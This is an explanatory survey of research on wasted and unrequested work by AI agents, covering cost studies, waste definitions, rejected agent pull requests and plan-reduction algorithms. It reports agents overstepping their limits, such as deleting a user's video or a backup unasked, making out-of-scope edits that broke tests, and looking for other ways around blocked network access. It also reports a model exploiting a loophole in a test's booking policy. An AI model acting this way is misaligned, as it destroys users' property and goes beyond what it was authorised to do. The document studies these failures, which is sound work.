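# Wasted work in autonomous AI agents: how to check that a planned task serves the user before running it

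## What counts as wasted work?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many turns. In each turn it calls a tool, such as a shell, a web browser or a file editor, reads the result and continues. People give agents software bugs to fix, flights to rebook and markets to research, and one request can start hours of unsupervised work. Some of that work may do nothing for the person who asked. Measuring this wasted work, or stopping it before it runs, requires a definition, and the definitions published so far don't agree.

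### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and the companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context (the text it has to work from) and tools, runs the actions specified in the model's output, and determines when to call the model again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the coding tool Claude Code as an example of a harness in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide adds that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and model together.

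A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, messages, tool calls and their results. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end its trajectory by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

Agents usually split a request into sub-tasks, which are parts of a plan that each have their own aim and take several actions. For example, "Time the database queries" is a sub-task, and running one query with a timer is one of its actions.

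The most important distinction is between the instruction, which is what the user wrote, and the intention, which is the result the user wants. The instruction describes only part of that result.

### A late sales report

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why the nightly sales report arrives late and fix it. The user doesn't say so, but presumably also wants the report's figures to stay the same, nothing else to break, and the report to be ready when the sales team starts work in the morning.

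The agent plans six sub-tasks. It will read the log of last night's run, time the database queries, add an index (a lookup structure that lets the database find rows without scanning a whole table), port the report to a new framework, build a dashboard, and test the fix.

Reading the log and timing the queries serve the user because the cause is still unknown and both can narrow it down. Testing the fix also serves the user, who asked for a report that arrives on time, because without a test the agent can't tell whether it will.

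Whether adding the index is wasted work depends on why the report is late, which the agent doesn't know yet. If one query scans millions of rows every night, an index may be all that's needed. If the shops send in their figures late, the index won't help. The agent may be able to find the cause by reading the log for ten minutes.

As things stand, neither the port nor the dashboard serves the user. The port could still be justified if the timings showed that the old framework itself causes the delay, but nothing so far suggests that. The dashboard would be justified only if the user wanted one, whatever the cause of the delay, and the agent can find that out by asking.

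Real agents do produce plans like this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, calls this "self-initiated overreach". In one recurring pattern, an agent given a narrow task also adds infrastructure or changes the architecture. In another, the agent treats a developer's question as permission to edit the code. In 39.29% of overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer meant, but in most, the analysis recorded no such misreading.

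### Cost, failure and harm are different things

A task can take a lot of time and tokens without being wasteful. On a large database, timing the queries might take an hour and many tokens, and the agent may need all of it. Opening the log a second time takes only two seconds, but it is wasted work because it adds nothing. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates token cost, the total spent on tokens, from token waste, the part of that spending that produced nothing useful. A team that only tries to reduce the total may cut reasoning that the task needed and leave the useless text in place.

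Failure and waste are also different. An agent can investigate the late report sensibly and still not find the cause, because nobody kept the log that would have shown it. Another agent can fix the report but waste work by building a useless dashboard along the way. Failure also depends on who is scoring. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy and used it to reach a better solution for the user than the test allowed for.

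Harm is the easiest to confuse with waste, since both often come from an agent doing more than the user asked. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video and save them as a file. The agent does this, checks the file, and then deletes the original video as if tidying up. The deletion takes only one short command, but the user loses the video. The dashboard, by contrast, takes a lot of work but is probably harmless.

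*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats actions like the deletion as a problem of authorisation, because the agent did something without permission. In paired scenarios on Claude Code, removing the text that declared what the agent was free to touch from the prompt raised the rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent was better at keeping to written limits than at working out the ones a user would take for granted.

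### Removable, redundant or misaligned

Zeng and colleagues define waste by removability. Content in a trajectory is waste if one could delete it without losing useful work. An LLM judge (a language model that labels the output of another model) reads each complete trajectory and marks every stretch that could go. To test the labels, the researchers then delete marked text and let the agent carry on without it. From reading trajectories by hand they had arrived at four patterns, which look like this in the sales example:

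- Restating. The agent copies out log lines that are still in its context, or repeats the whole plan before each step.
- Fetching again. It reopens the log although nothing has changed in it.
- Padding. It announces that it will now open the log, then opens it, then signs off with a pleasantry.
- Detour. It times every query, a reasonable thing to try, and the delay turns out to lie in the mail server.

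Restating, fetching again and padding make up what they call strict waste, because a better-behaved agent could leave them out. They count detours separately because exploration is sometimes necessary.

The judge's instructions settle several close calls. Rerunning a test after an edit is not a repeat, because the earlier result no longer holds. Copying a rule from the standing instructions counts as restating, but applying it to the current case produces something new and is kept. A second look that the user asked for counts as a detour, not as fetching again.

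*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a memory system for agents, uses a different test to count the pointless actions that poor memory causes. It classes an action as redundant only when the action reveals no new information, changes nothing that matters to the task, and meets no precondition of a later step. It judges each action only on information available before the action ran, so exploring something unverified is never redundant merely because a shorter route turned out to exist.

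Their five categories come from text-based games about household chores, but they apply fairly easily to office work. Reading the log again is a re-observation. Timing further queries after finding the one that takes fifty minutes is an unnecessary search. Building the dashboard is an unnecessary manipulation, meaning a change irrelevant to the task. Logging in again with the password that the database has just rejected is a failed retry, and creating an index that already exists is a repeated operation. Repeating an action is not necessarily wasteful, however. In the games, trying a locked door again is redundant unless the agent has since found the key, and a second look at a room is often necessary after something in it has changed.

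Ning and colleagues study computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions. First, it must serve the user's instruction rather than another directive, such as text that an attacker has planted on a web page. Second, it must have no unauthorised or undesired consequences. Third, there must be a reasonable interpretation in which it contributes, directly or indirectly, to the user's task. An action that fails any of these conditions is misaligned. An aligned action may still be inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful, as long as it is a genuine attempt to complete the user's task.

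Ning and colleagues built a benchmark on this definition. Its annotators were told to prefer the label "aligned" where an action could plausibly support the user's objective. Waiting, clicking on an empty part of the screen, recovering from an error and checking that a downloaded file exists all count as aligned.

Applied to the sales report, the definitions come apart as follows.

| What the agent does | Zeng and colleagues: removable? | Ding and colleagues: redundant? | Ning and colleagues: misaligned? |
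|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the unchanged log a second time | Yes, fetching again | Yes, re-observation | No, only inefficient |
| Times the queries, though the fault lies in the mail server | Yes, but as a detour | No | No |
| Keeps retrying a download that the network blocks | Often not marked | Yes, failed retry | No, an attempt to recover |
| Builds the dashboard | Yes, filed under detour | Yes, unnecessary manipulation | Yes, unless one reads it as monitoring |
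| Deletes an old backup to free disk space, which speeds up the report | No | No | Yes, unauthorised |

Something like the blocked download happened when Zeng and colleagues cut off their agents' internet access. The agents often kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach what was blocked. Their output rose substantially, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge found many of the retries reasonable when considered one at a time. The researchers list this as a limitation of their metric. Ding and colleagues' category of failed retries fits this behaviour better because it depends on whether the agent did anything about the cause of the failure before trying again.

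The dashboard shows a different weakness, which is that Zeng and colleagues define a detour in two ways. The body of their paper describes it as exploration that seemed reasonable when the agent attempted it, but their instructions to the judge cover any step the agent need not have taken. Under those instructions, a dashboard that nobody asked for gets the same label as a reasonable measurement that found nothing. This hardly matters for adding up a bill, but it matters a great deal for deciding which sub-tasks to let through, because the dashboard was a poor choice and the measurement was bad luck.

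Misalignment includes more than waste. For example, deleting the backup helps the report, so the step is neither removable nor redundant, but it is still misaligned because the backup belongs to the user, who never agreed to lose it.

### What one can know beforehand

A pre-execution check tests, before an action or sub-task runs, whether it serves the user's intention. Ning and colleagues define the check's inputs as $(I, \tau_{<t}, o_t, a_t)$, where $I$ is the user's instruction, $\tau_{<t}$ is the history before the current turn $t$, $o_t$ is the current observation (in their work, a screenshot), and $a_t$ is the proposed action. The inputs don't include the action's result or anything that happens later.

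The removability test needs both the earlier and the later turns. Zeng and colleagues' judge receives the whole trajectory, and for each piece of text it keeps, it must name the later turns that depend on it. Before an action runs, there are no later turns to name. The researchers met this limit when they tried removing waste from an agent's reasoning during the run. They restricted the judge in that experiment to restating and padding, because recognising a detour may require information from later turns. They also left out repeated fetches, but only because those are tool calls and the experiment dealt with reasoning. The history is enough to identify a repeated fetch, since it shows that the agent has already read the log. Part of the removability test therefore works in advance, and where that part concerns actions, the redundancy test already covers it.

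Redundancy and alignment can both serve as checks before a task runs, but the redundancy check needs one change. Whether an action reveals new information depends on its result, so beforehand one can only ask whether there is reason to expect something new. Wasted work is then work that, given what was known before it ran, could not be expected to help bring about what the user wants. The dashboard and the second reading of the log are both wasted work by this definition, but timing the queries is not, regardless of the results.

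Neither test accounts for how much effort a step takes, though. Porting the report to a new framework has a small chance of making it faster, so it is hard to call redundant, and it arguably contributes to the task. But it is a bad first step, because checking the log takes almost no effort.

Text that an agent has already gathered can also stop being useful as the task proceeds. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 100 trajectories from Trae Agent, a coding agent, and sorts the waste in them into useless, redundant and expired information. Information expires when an agent opens several files to look for a fault and finds it in one, because it no longer needs most of what it read in the others. Removing that text from the context saves tokens, but the agent found the fault by opening those files, so a check that stopped it from reading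 them would also have prevented the repair.

The same reasoning is also a case against counting detours as errors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the report is late because of a slow query, a 30% chance that it is because of late data from the shops, and a 20% chance that it is because of the mail server, and that checking each takes the same effort. The agent's best strategy is to check the most likely cause first and work down. On average it then needs 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 checks, of which 0.7 find nothing, and half of all runs include at least one fruitless check. These numbers are invented, but any real uncertainty about the cause gives a similar result. Zeng and colleagues also found that detours were the largest part of the waste in almost every model they tested, so a score that counted them as errors would largely measure exploration that may have been sensible.

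Exploration becomes wasted work once the question is settled. If an agent has found the fifty-minute query that delayed the report and then investigates the mail server, it is looking for a cause it has already found, and this is clear before it takes the next step. Until then, checks that find nothing are a necessary part of the diagnosis. If an agent is penalized for them, it can raise its score by adding the index without diagnosing the problem, but the report will still be late in half of the runs.

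## How much of an agent's work is wasted, and what does it cost?

About 18% of the text that agents write could be cut without losing useful work, according to Zeng and colleagues, who applied their removability test to six recent models. That figure includes detours, many of which made sense when the agent took them, so the share that someone could have recognised as useless beforehand is probably smaller. It also covers only output tokens, which the model writes, and most of an agent's bill comes from input tokens, which it reads.

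### What six models wasted

The models were Kimi-K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They worked through four benchmarks, or sets of test tasks. SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and MCP-Atlas uses open-ended tasks with many unfamiliar tools. The other two cover customer service and general tool use. Only Kimi-K3 shows its full reasoning, so the comparison between models is limited to visible replies and tool calls.

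The share of waste varied much more between benchmarks than between models. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents first had to find out which tools they needed and took more detours. Longer runs weren't reliably more wasteful than short ones, and models that wasted less didn't have lower success rates. Agents still differed widely. On more than 45% of the tasks, one agent wasted more output than another agent wrote in total while solving the same task.

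Some of the waste came from the harness. Three harnesses started the coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, so imports failed and the model tried again, in run after run. One harness also offered the model a timeout setting that the harness's own software then rejected. The user pays for the wasted work, but no check on the plan would catch it, because the planned steps were sensible.

### Deleting the marked text

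The 18% depends on an LLM judge's classification of what is waste, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether removing that waste affected the agent's results. They stopped runs of Kimi-K3 a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, cut the strict waste (restating, repeated fetches and padding) from what the model had written so far, and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved as many tasks with the cut as without it at all three points.

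On MCP-Atlas, cuts after the second or third turn also made little difference, but a cut after the first turn lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from success to failure, and none went the other way. If the cuts had no effect, all nine changes would go the same way only about once in 256 times, so the drop is unlikely to be noise. Under the judge's instructions, repeating the request counts as restating even at the start of a task, and the deleted text made up almost half of what the model had written by then. A model that restates an unfamiliar task may also be working out what the task is.

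In a further experiment, a judge removed restating and padding from the model's reasoning at every turn, before the model chose its next action.

| Reasoning deleted | Success on SWE-bench Verified | Success on MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restating and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All of it | 73.0% | 56.0% |

So the model needs its reasoning, but needs the marked part far less than the rest. This procedure doesn't save money as it stands, because the model has already written the reasoning that the judge deletes, the judge has to read it, and the model then writes its reply again. The experiment shows roughly how much reasoning a better-trained model could leave out.

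The deletion tests for success covered strict waste only. Detours, the largest part of the 18%, still depend on the judge's word.

### Paying again for the same step

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness usually resends the whole history at every turn. In a run of $N$ turns, text that enters the context at turn $k$ goes through the model another $N-k$ times. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* reports that an average trajectory on SWE-bench Verified has 48,400 tokens over 40 steps but adds up to about a million tokens of use, so the model processes each token about 20 times on average.

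In one of its examples, an agent ran a test suite at step 19 and got back 1,995 tokens, of which 1,714 were mostly a list of tests that had passed. If the run had lasted 40 steps, that list would have added another 36,000 input tokens.

Providers reduce this cost by caching context that the model has already processed and charging much less for reading it again. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each, and broke down the costs for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cached input was still the largest expense in every phase of the work, from setting up to summarising the fix, although an output token costs many times more than a cached one.

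The 18% that Zeng and colleagues report covers only the tokens an agent writes. A command that opens the sales log takes perhaps ten output tokens, but the log itself may add thousands of input tokens, which they don't count. Their measure therefore counts a wordy sign-off as more waste than a pointless file read that costs far more. A company also cannot multiply its bill by 18% to find what it wastes. If output made up a fifth of the bill, cutting 18% of the output would save 3.6% of the bill directly, plus the cost of whatever the missing steps would have added to later turns.

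Trimming old text from the context saves more. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* used a cheaper model to do this during the run, which cut input tokens by 39.9–59.7% and total cost by 21.1–35.9% at the same success rate. In *TraceLite*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) deleted overlapping text and turned older tool results into compact images, which saved 33% of input tokens and 21% of the cost. Cost falls by a smaller percentage than input tokens, presumably because much of the deleted text was cheap cached input and changing the history invalidates part of the cache.

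Savings like these don't mean that the agent did useless work. On 100 tasks, Xiao and colleagues told an agent at the start where each fault was and left out the search that had found it. The agent solved 78 tasks instead of 77 and used 30% fewer input tokens, but it could skip the search only because the search had already been done.

### Agents are poor at predicting the bill

The cost of a run is hard to predict, even for a familiar task. Bai and colleagues found that when the same agent attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases token use differed by a factor of 30. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next, then levelled off with further spending. In the expensive attempts, the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

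They also had each agent look around the codebase and estimate its token use before starting. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, which explains only about 15% of the variation, and every model guessed too low. For two of the models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task. These models are older than the ones in the waste study, and newer ones may estimate better, but the results suggest that a user shouldn't rely on an agent's assurance that a sub-task will use few tokens.

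There is less evidence on what companies spend. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* reports that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, used about 100 billion tokens a day with Claude 4 Sonnet in September 2025, and that 99% of them were input tokens. It also cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 53% of participants called the cost of agents a barrier. That figure reflects opinions about prices and doesn't show how much of the money is spent on useless work.

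### What the wording of a request does

A user can also cause extra work without changing the task. Weinberger and Hozez tested this in 4,644 runs for *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026). Both work at PointFive, which sells software for cutting cloud-computing costs, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But they registered their hypotheses and thresholds before looking at results, and confirmed the main effects on held-back tasks.

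The experiments tested six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 small coding tasks. In the main comparisons, only an added sentence differed, while the goal, acceptance criteria and test command stayed the same. Hidden tests determined whether the agent had succeeded.

The added instruction that increased token use the most told the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one. It multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, depending on the model. The agents considered about 3.5 more approaches per run and discarded three of them. The success rate was 95.2% with the instruction and 96.5% without it, a difference too small to show that the instruction helped or hurt. Asking for certainty multiplied reasoning tokens by 1.3 to 1.9. Repeating the requirements at length had almost no effect, so the increase depended on the work an instruction asked for rather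 than its length.

The three discarded designs are wasted work if the user only wanted a working fix, but not if they wanted to see the alternatives. The tasks were also poorly suited to showing the benefits of comparing designs. They involved fewer than four files, and the agents solved nearly all of them anyway. Essentially none required a choice of architecture, where comparing designs might well help.

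A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean many wasted tokens either. In a follow-up with Kimi-K3, the same instruction multiplied reasoning by 16.6, because that model normally reasons very little on such tasks. It wasted a median of 625 tokens, compared with 1,606 for an older Kimi model with a much smaller ratio.

### Did extra checking make runs eighteen times dearer?

Weinberger and Hozez measured redundant verification, which means retesting something already settled. An LLM judge read the reasoning in 2,801 runs and graded how much redundant verification each run contained.

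| Redundant verification | Runs | Median cost, relative to runs with none | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Level 1 | 835 | 1.48 | 8 |
| Level 2 | 168 | 2.36 | 9 |
| Level 3 or more | 213 | 18.25 | 15 |

The 18-fold difference in cost may not be due to excessive checking alone, because the comparison pools runs instead of matching them by harness, model and task. The 213 runs may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to checking.

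The harness is the most likely explanation. The experiment used Pi, a lean harness with four tools, and Claude Code, which came with 24. On matched tasks, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success. It also ran many more tests, which made up about half of its tool calls, compared with 22% of Pi's. If most of the heavy checking happened in Claude Code, the table largely compares an expensive harness with a cheap one. This fits the table's figures, in which tool calls rose by a factor of 2.5 and cost by a factor of 18, so the cost per call rose about sevenfold. Claude Code sends a fixed block of instructions and tool descriptions on every turn that is 12 to 15 times as long as Pi's, which could account for that increase. Task difficulty may also play a part, since a struggling agent will probably spend more and test more.

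The experiments on wording give better evidence of cause because the researchers changed only the instruction. Telling the open-weight models to be certain beyond doubt added one redundant check, 1.75 tool calls after the tests had passed, and about four seconds. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, where cost per success rose by a factor of 2.7 before cache discounts. Pressure to verify therefore costs money, but these experiments don't support a general factor of 18.

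### Cost per successful task

A cheap agent that usually fails isn't economical, which is why Weinberger and Hozez divide cost by the chance of success:

$$\text{cost per successful task} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\Pr(S=1)}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of one run, $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the average cost over all runs, including failed ones, and $S=1$ means that the run succeeded. If every attempt costs \$1 and half of them succeed, one success costs \$2 on average. This assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the user can tell when one has worked.

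They used the measure on 25 harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, varying the effort setting that controls how much a model reasons.

| Effort | Claude Opus 5: solved | Cost per solved task | Claude Sonnet 5: solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 of 25 | \$0.75 | 12 of 25 | \$1.76 |
| High | 18 of 25 | \$1.89 | 19 of 25 | \$2.32 |
| Extra high | 16 of 25 | \$3.62 | 17 of 25 | \$3.00 |

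For Opus 5, more effort mostly just raised the cost. For Sonnet 5, moving from low to high effort roughly doubled the cost of an attempt, from \$0.84 to \$1.76, but the agent solved seven more tasks, so the cost per solved task rose by only a third. These samples are small, and when the researchers reran ten tasks that the agent had solved at only one of the two effort settings, it solved six of them at both.

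The Sonnet figures also show a weakness of the formula. It favours low effort, which left 13 of the 25 tasks unsolved. Retrying a task doesn't help if the low setting can never solve it, and a user who values a fix at \$50 will pay the extra 56 cents.

Still, cost per success shows overspending that removability misses. Zeng and colleagues raised Kimi-K3's reasoning effort from high to maximum, which used another 0.80 million tokens without a measurable gain in success. On tasks that both settings solved, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much, but the removable share rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. Most of the extra reasoning contributed to the run it was in, even though the agent could reach the same result by a shorter route.

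Neither measure accounts for whether the user wanted everything the agent built. An agent that fixes the late sales report and adds a dashboard counts as successful if the report passes its tests.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The published shares of waste run from under a fifth to well over half, mostly because they are shares of different things.

| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
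|---|---|---|
| Output tokens that a judge marked as removable | About 18% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Reasoning tokens that a judge marked as restating or padding | 41–46% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Input tokens saved by trimming the history | 39.9–59.7% | *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* |
| Tool results that share text with another result in the same run | 41.75% | Xiao and colleagues |
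| File views and edits that repeat an earlier one, in the costlier models | About 50% | Bai and colleagues |

Several of these figures are not estimates of wasted work. An agent that edits a file twice may be correcting its first attempt, and two tool results can share a line because both were needed. Even for a single habit, the figure depends heavily on the definition. The judge in the wording experiments saw some redundant verification in 43% of the runs it read, including things like rereading a finished file to be sure. A mechanical count found that only 6% of runs repeated a test after it had passed, with no edit in between.

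Token use also varies by model. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, and the gap remained on tasks that every model solved. Estimates for small models can be far higher than 18%. In experiments with CARE-PO, a method for training agents, 61–68% of a small model's tool calls were removable.

Some calls are necessary but could have been merged. Suppose the agent investigating the sales report needs the log, the schedule and the configuration file, and opens them in three separate turns. One command could have opened all three, and each extra turn sent the whole history through the model again. A researcher who counts mergeable calls will count two of the three as wasteful. That is reasonable for budgeting, but it would be a mistake when checking whether a step serves the user, since all three calls did.

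### Time, side effects and reviewers

Wasted work also takes time. In experiments by Weinberger and Hozez, asking the open-weight models to think very deeply roughly doubled how long a run took, though the agents called the same tools as before. On the 25 harder tasks, all six timeouts happened at the two higher effort settings.

Extra work also gives an agent more chances to change something it should have left alone. When the prompt invited agents to tidy up neighbouring code, two models edited files outside the task in 5–8% of runs, compared with almost none under most other wordings. Asking for several approaches also raised the rate of out-of-scope edits on easy tasks. In one of the harder tasks, an agent at the extra-high setting widened the scope of its fix and broke tests that had passed. Cutting effort is also risky. When the specification was ambiguous, telling agents to stop early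 made them miss a requirements file.

Reviewing an agent's work may be the largest cost, and it is the one researchers have measured least. An attempt at one of the harder tasks cost roughly \$0.50 to \$2.30 in model fees. If a developer earning \$60 an hour spends half an hour reading a dashboard nobody requested, the review costs \$30.

Much of the evidence on reviewing comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers either merge or close. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined rejected pull requests and found that all those turned down for their size came from agents, although people submit oversized changes too. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found that 15.4% of merged agent pull requests needed feedback or corrections from reviewers. They did not measure how long this took.

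### What rejected pull requests reveal about intention

In the sample of *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers merged 475 of 567 agent pull requests and 516 of 567 human ones. The reasons for rejection are less damning than these totals, though a closed pull request looks like clear waste because nobody used the agent's code.

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests by five coding agents for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, and 562 were still accessible. No person had meaningfully responded to 228 of those. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated builds or tests. Maintainers had rejected only 24 as unwanted features, and that group includes changes they complained were too old or too big to review.

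Duplicates look like the best candidates for a pre-execution check, because an agent can search a project's open pull requests before it starts. But *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) doesn't separate bugs that somebody else had already fixed from bugs that somebody else fixed at the same time in its count of 142. The agent's work was wasted from the start if the other fix already existed, but it may have had no way of knowing about a fix that was still under way.

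Many rejections have nothing to do with the quality of the work. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests that had each received at least one human comment. They attributed 35.7% of the rejections to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% to workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and found no visible reason for the other 33.1%. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) includes cases in which the agent had merely reached its provider's request limit.

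A rejection also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent misunderstood its user, because the maintainer who closes a pull request may not be the person who gave the instruction. One developer in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* described a submission as "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this", so the developer got what they wanted even though the code went unused.

A merge is equally weak evidence that the work was useful. Of the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% showed no feedback or corrections from a reviewer, which could mean the work was good or nobody looked closely. A merged change can also contain a feature that its user never needed, which the maintainers then have to look after.

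## Can it be proved that a step contributes to the goal?

In classical planning, it is possible to prove that a step contributes to the goal. Classical planning is a branch of AI in which a person describes a situation as a set of facts, and software searches for a sequence of actions that makes the desired facts true. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A program can use this description to check whether a plan would still reach the goal with a step removed, without running any actions.

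Language-model agents rarely have such a description. The planning research is still useful for them because it defines a useless step exactly. It also shows that the obvious test, deleting one step at a time, misses some useless steps even when the description is complete.

### Definitions

A state $s$ is the set of facts that hold at some moment. An action $a$ can run in $s$ if its preconditions are all in $s$, and running it produces the state $(s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$, where $\text{del}(a)$ and $\text{add}(a)$ are the sets of facts it removes and adds. The goal $G$ is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions in which every action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains $G$.

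Eugene Fink and Qiang Yang began to formalise useless steps in 1992. In a follow-up, Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, ordered several definitions from weak to strong. Four terms matter here:

- A plan reduction is a plan obtained by deleting steps from another plan, keeping the order of the rest, that still reaches the goal.
- An action is justified if deleting it alone breaks the plan. Fink and Yang call this "well-justified", to distinguish it from a weaker condition.
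- A plan is perfectly justified if it has no shorter reduction, so that no group of steps can go either.
- A minimal reduction is the cheapest of all the reductions of a plan.

### The truck that drives back

Suppose a truck and a parcel are both at A, and the goal is to have the parcel at B. The plan has five steps:

1. Drive from A to B.
2. Drive from B back to A.
3. Load the parcel at A.
4. Drive from A to B.
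5. Unload the parcel at B.

The first two drives are useless, but testing the steps one at a time doesn't reveal this. Without step 1, the truck is still at A, so it can't drive away from B in step 2. Without step 2, the truck is at B and can't load a parcel at A. Deleting any of the other three steps leaves the parcel undelivered. Every action is therefore justified, but the plan isn't perfectly justified, because removing steps 1 and 2 together leaves a plan that still delivers the parcel.

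Fink and Yang make the same point with the example of a cup that someone fills, empties and fills again. A coding agent follows this pattern when it makes an edit that breaks the tests and then reverts it.

### Action Elimination

A method called Action Elimination catches the truck's detour. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, describe it as a loop over the actions in a plan, starting with the first:

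1. Delete the action provisionally.
2. Go through the later actions in order, simulating their effects. Delete any action whose preconditions no longer hold.
3. If the goal holds at the end, make the deletions permanent. If it doesn't, put everything back. Then move on to the next remaining action.

In the truck plan, the method first deletes the drive to B. The drive back can no longer run, so the method deletes that too. The truck is still at A, where it can load the parcel before driving off to deliver it. Because the parcel still arrives, the method keeps both deletions. Deleting any of the three remaining actions leaves the parcel undelivered, so the method puts each of them back.

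This check is fast. For a plan of $n$ actions with at most $p$ preconditions each, the running time grows with $n^2 \times p$. A plan of 100 actions needs at most about 5,000 tests of whether an action can still run.

The method is also greedy, meaning it accepts the first deletion that works and never reconsiders it, so the remaining plan can take more work than necessary. Suppose an agent has to correct a script, move its start time and notify the sales team. It runs one command that makes the first two changes, then rolls both back. It then corrects the script, notifies the team and moves the start time in three separate steps.

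Action Elimination deletes the first command, which makes the rollback impossible, and keeps the last three steps. None of these can be removed, so the result is perfectly justified. But the agent could have done the job in two steps by keeping only the first command and the notification. This example takes its structure from *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025), which uses it to show that removing loops can miss the optimal plan. The paper also notes that Fink and Yang had already published essentially the same greedy method in 1992.

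A single pass can also miss removable steps. If an agent backs up a configuration file, overwrites it and restores it from the backup, the method first tries removing the backup step. It has to keep that step, because without the backup the file would stay overwritten. It then removes the overwriting and restoring steps. The backup is now unnecessary, but a single pass doesn't check it again.

### Finding the cheapest reduction

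To find the minimal reduction, a program has to consider combinations of steps. A 50-step plan has $2^{50}$ subsequences, or about a million billion. Checking any one of them is easy, but finding the best is NP-hard, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the length of the plan in the worst case.

Salerno and colleagues turn the problem into another planning task, so that existing planning software can solve it. They add a counter that tracks the position in the original plan and replace each action with two versions. The "apply" version has the action's usual preconditions, effects and cost, and moves the counter forward by one. The "skip" version only moves the counter forward by one and has zero cost. The new task keeps the original goal and also requires the counter to reach the end of the plan. The lowest-cost solution is a minimal reduction. In the script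 example, it would apply the first command, skip two steps, apply the notification and skip the last step.

The effort can be worthwhile, because even planners that don't use language models often produce plans with redundant actions when they are built for speed. In the most extreme cases that Salerno and colleagues report, 50% and 55% of the actions were redundant.

A related question arises when a user cuts the budget after the agent has planned the work. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, give every goal fact $p$ a value $u(p)$ and look for the subsequence with the highest total value at a cost of at most $b$:

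$$\max \sum_{p} u(p)\,x_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i)\,y_i \le b$$

Here $x_p$ is 1 if $p$ holds at the end, $c(a_i)$ is the cost of action $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the plan keeps the action and 0 if it skips it. Further constraints ensure that an action runs only when its preconditions hold. Their refined model of July 2026 drops the separate variables for skipped actions, since $y_i = 0$ already marks them, and tracks each fact only at the steps that can change it. Within 30 minutes per problem, it solved all 266 test problems at three budget levels, including some whose original plans had over 1,000 actions. The earlier version solved 255.

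However, this model doesn't necessarily remove waste, because it maximises value without rewarding spending below the limit. If the budget covers the whole plan, the original plan counts as optimal even if some of its steps are useless.

Computational difficulty is probably a minor obstacle for agents. A plan with six sub-tasks has only 64 subsequences, and a program could check them all instantly if it had a formal description to check them against.

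### A necessary step in a poor plan

Even a minimal reduction can be a wasteful way to reach the goal, because deleting steps never introduces better ones. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2026) gives an example in which one lift carries two passengers in nine actions, none of which can be removed. If a second lift is already on one passenger's floor, using it replaces four actions with three and makes one of the first lift's journeys unnecessary, which shortens the plan to seven actions.

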